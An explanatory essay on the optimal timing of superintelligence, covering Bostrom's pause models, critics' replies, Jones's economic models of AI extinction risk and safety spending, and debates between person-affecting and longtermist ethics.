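If the risk starts at 20% in this scenario, the best policy is to pause for about nine months after AGI arrives. If it starts at 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. If people could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, the best policy at either level of risk would be to skip the five-year wait and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should develop AGI quickly and then be ready to slow down before using it fully.

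A slump does the opposite, because it lengthens the time before AGI. In this scenario, an extra year before AGI lowers a 20% risk by one percentage point, while the first four months of delay after AGI lower it by about six. At the real death rate, the extra year harms people alive today as much as about 0.6 points of added risk would, so the year is still slightly worthwhile if safety research keeps its pace. If the slump halves that pace, the extra year does slightly more harm than good, even before counting lost income.

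Better medicine would lower people's risk of dying while they wait for AI. Bostrom gives the example of a breakthrough that will soon cut the rate of age-related decline by 90%. People could then wait fifty years for AI with less risk of dying than they now face in ten. But an innovation slump would probably slow medicine too, so the risk of dying during the resulting delay would stay high.

The paper doesn't recommend any particular policy. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, it could move AI work into military programmes, or come so early that people see no point in it and refuse to pause again when it would help.

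### Replies to Bostrom

Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, finds it very uncharacteristic of Bostrom to consider only people alive today, since Bostrom's earlier work on the vast number of future people helped found longtermism. Bostrom had openly limited his analysis in this way. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he added that he regards the person-affecting view as only one part of a more complicated ethics, and thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies.

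Oliver Habryka replied in the same discussion that the paper too often leaves out the condition that only present people matter. For example, it calls surgery the appropriate comparison without that qualification. He also pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have bet humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. This is a good objection to counting only present people, though earlier generations had no technology that offered a serious chance of immortality.

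Another reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to mean the expected share of humanity that dies. Under the simplest model, killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would then count as an improvement. Bostrom answered that this model measures only average life expectancy, leaving out both fairness and the possibility that each extra year is worth less than the last.

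The paper also compares a long life only with death. A reader called cousin_it feared that a small group might control superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which many people would consider worse than dying. If such an outcome is at all likely, people alive today have a selfish reason to wait longer than the tables suggest.

### What extra wealth is worth

Economists have asked a similar question about income. In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of destroying humanity. Society can run the AI for as long as it likes and then switch it off permanently. The total risk therefore grows the longer the AI runs, whereas Bostrom treats it as a single risk at launch.

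Jones assumes that a year of life is now worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption. Running the AI for another year carries that risk but raises consumption by 10%, so it is worthwhile. As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people value safety more as they get richer. They should switch off the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the 1% risk then offsets the 10% gain.

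How soon this happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2 and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

| γ | AI runs for | Consumption grows | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
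| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.3-fold | 2% |

A small change in γ shifts the recommended policy from accepting a one-in-three chance of human extinction to being very cautious. Doubling the yearly risk to 2% has an even sharper effect. The danger then costs 12% of consumption from the start, so society should never switch on the AI, whatever γ is.

If γ is 2 or more, extra consumption can do only a limited amount of good. With γ at 2 and the same value of life, even infinite consumption would make a year of life only about a sixth better than it is today. A person should then accept at most a one-in-seven risk of death to get it.

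These figures are for someone with a typical income in a rich country. With γ at 2, a person who consumes a fifth as much would want the AI to run for about 21 years and accept a 19% risk. This supports the view that delay harms the poor most, provided the new wealth reaches them.

If AI lengthens life, a large risk can be worth taking even when γ is high, because extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra consumption does. Suppose that 1% of people die each year and that each future year counts for 1% less than the one before. Life is then worth about 50 present-day years. If AI halved the death rate, that would rise to 67 years, enough to justify a one-off 25% risk of extinction even if nobody got any richer. Jones and Bostrom therefore agree more than they seem to. Most of the case for hurrying comes from longer lives, so someone who expects AI to bring only wealth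 has much less reason to take the risk.

The basic model has no option to wait while AI becomes safer. Houlden (2024) added this option in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, along with growth that continues without AI. In August 2025 he reported that his code had mistakenly selected the best of the nearby choices instead of the best one overall. In the corrected results, a pause is the best choice in some cases where the original code had missed it.

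People can also make AI safer by spending money instead of waiting. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares futures that range from human extinction to great abundance. It concludes that even a low probability of extinction justifies large spending on AI safety, and that in some cases people would do better not to develop transformative AI at all. Jones's model shows why the sums are so large. With γ at 1, a person should be willing to give up almost 6% of their consumption permanently to remove a 1% risk of extinction, and about 45% to remove a 10% risk.

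Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, reaches a similar conclusion starting from the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States in effect gave up about 4% of a year's GDP to deal with a risk of death of about 0.3%, and many experts think the danger from AI is at least that large. In most versions of his model, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce that danger, even if future generations count for nothing. The right amount depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk, which nobody knows. But if it works reasonably well, people alive today would gain more from faster safety research than from a slump that delayed AI and left less money for that research.

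### Whose interests count

Delay matters far less than the risk of extinction if all future people count as much as those alive now. Bostrom himself argued this in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Galaxies last for billions of years, so a civilisation that spreads through space a little later loses only a tiny fraction of what it could achieve. He estimated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same reasoning, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one in a hundred million.

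On this view, a slump would still be a disaster if it raised the total risk of extinction, even if the lost decade itself mattered little.

The main objection to this view is that it gives almost no weight to people alive today. More than 600 million people die in a decade, and their deaths would matter less than a change in risk far too small to measure. A government that accepted this view could justify almost any sacrifice by claiming a tiny benefit to the distant future.

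Counting only present people has a different problem. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a woman deciding when to have a child. If she conceives now, the child will have a disease and die at forty. If she waits two months, she will have a different child, who will live to eighty. Most people think she should wait. But the child conceived now would have a life worth living and could not have been born later, so conceiving now harms nobody.

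*My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* develops this problem. Many defenders of these views hold that an action can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and that existing is neither better nor worse for a person than never existing. Together these claims imply that creating happy people isn't good and that creating miserable people isn't bad. Few people can accept the second conclusion, which matters here because badly designed AI could shape the lives of everyone born afterwards.

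Most people probably don't fully hold either view. Jan Kulveit, another critic in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, noted that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom replied that people also love their parents, who need AI sooner.

One reader added a modest concern for later generations to Bostrom's basic model. If the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the selfish choice is to wait eight months, which gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Someone willing to give up a tenth of that for future generations, leaving 1,008 years, would wait eleven years. By then, the risk would have fallen to about 6%.
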